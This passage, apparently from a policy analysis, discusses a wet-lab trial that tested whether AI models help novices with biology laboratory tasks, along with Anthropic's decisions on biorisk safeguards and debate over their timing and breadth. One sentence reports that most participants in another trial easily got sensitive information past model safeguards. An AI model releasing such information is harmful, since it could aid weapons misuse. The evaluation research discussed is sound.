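The main result is based on nine successes. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, so the ratio of 0.79 is no evidence that AI made people less likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

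Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The estimate of 1.42 deserves less weight than a planned analysis because Hong and colleagues chose the statistical model behind it after seeing how few people had succeeded. The estimate's upper limit makes a very large average effect from these AI models unlikely.

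That upper limit of 2.62 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's line of 2.8, because Hong and colleagues compared the chances of completing a task, while Anthropic compared marks for written plans. Participants in the laboratory trial also did the tasks separately and did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. A large effect in such a trial would therefore be strong evidence that AI helps novices with laboratory tasks, but not that they could complete every step needed to make a weapon.

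### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic says it is in a "zone of ambiguity" on biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the results are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low, but they also "aren't sufficient" to show that it is high.

Anthropic says it supported an "extensive wet-lab trial" and calls the results ambiguous. This is almost certainly Active Site's trial. In 2025 Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Hong and colleagues name both Sentinel Bio and the Forum as funders.

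That trial also shows why laboratory evidence arrives late. A team of four spent more than a year setting it up, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), and developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. Participants got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late for either to make much difference. When the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had already moved on to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

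The METR author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to interpret scores on the quick tests. If researchers knew how much models with a given score helped novices, they could interpret the next model's score without waiting for another trial. The cost is manageable, since Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million. But the plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds that its model helps novices too much, which a developer cannot do after publishing the model's weights.

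Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models despite this ambiguity, but it says its uncertainty also weakened the case for action across the industry. Evidence that justifies one company's precaution may be far too weak to convince a competitor or a legislature that would face different burdens.

### Two readings of a small effect

The laboratory result may mean that question tests overstate the danger. Experts write the questions in technical language and can judge the answers, but a novice may not know what to ask next. Participants' opinions fit this interpretation. Between weeks two and eight, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, although people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a task conveys more than reading about it.

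The trial may instead have missed a real effect because it was too small, its participants used AI poorly or its models were too old. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, which may be much less practice than a determined attacker would get. But people who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task, so more use alone probably would not have improved the results.

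In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' chat logs and notebooks from a task that required some choices on a computer before the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21%, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work, so the success rate at the bench was 41%.

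The models had often given bad advice at the computer stage, which requires no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. The 41% may overestimate what better advice would achieve, because the 29 participants who chose correctly may also have been the more able ones.

Both readings therefore seem partly right. Models that beat experts on question tests still misled novices on a task that needed no laboratory skill, so the tests overstated how useful the models of mid-2025 were to beginners. But bad advice is likely to be a much shorter-lived barrier than poor laboratory skill, because developers can fix the advice with the next model.

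Repeating the trial with the same tasks and current models would show how much the models' age mattered. Adding a group with several weeks' practice in using AI would test whether inexperience limited people's performance. The repeat would also need more participants. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If well-practised users of current models still did no better than people without AI in a trial of that size, there would be a strong case that question tests overstate the danger. Meanwhile, researchers can put the 2025 participants' questions to each new model within days, although this checks only the advice, not what people do with it.

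### Too early or too late?

Those who think the safeguards came too early can point out that Anthropic acted on markers far from the capability. In June 2025, Ho and Berg questioned in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests assess an amateur's chances of developing a weapon. The laboratory trial then gave novices several models, including Opus 4 itself, and found no significant improvement on its main measure. According to METR's author, the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

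The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggers a switch from Fable 5 to a weaker model. This is a good objection to their breadth, but Anthropic could narrow the classifiers without removing them.

The argument that the safeguards came too late is based partly on earlier models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert baseline in virology, and Anthropic released it with ordinary protections. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models of the time despite their safeguards. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the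 simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills.

On balance, the timing of Anthropic's decision in May 2025 looks defensible. The trial result was very near the line and outside experts reported increased risk, so Anthropic could hardly have put the probability of the capability below 4.8%, the threshold for acting in the earlier example. Waiting for the laboratory trial would have delayed the decision by nine months. METR's author adds that classifiers take months to build and that using them early helps developers reduce false alarms.

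If Anthropic had removed the safeguards after the trial, it would soon have needed them again. In April 2026 the company still found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had crossed the novice threshold, but in June it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having the capability. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the next threshold, which covers help for expert teams developing new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

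Outside reviewers at MCNAIR have since urged Anthropic to develop new tests for that threshold with third parties, expand its trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. Trials with experts will be harder to run than Active Site's trial, because experts are harder to recruit than students and original research is harder to score than whether someone has completed a known procedure.
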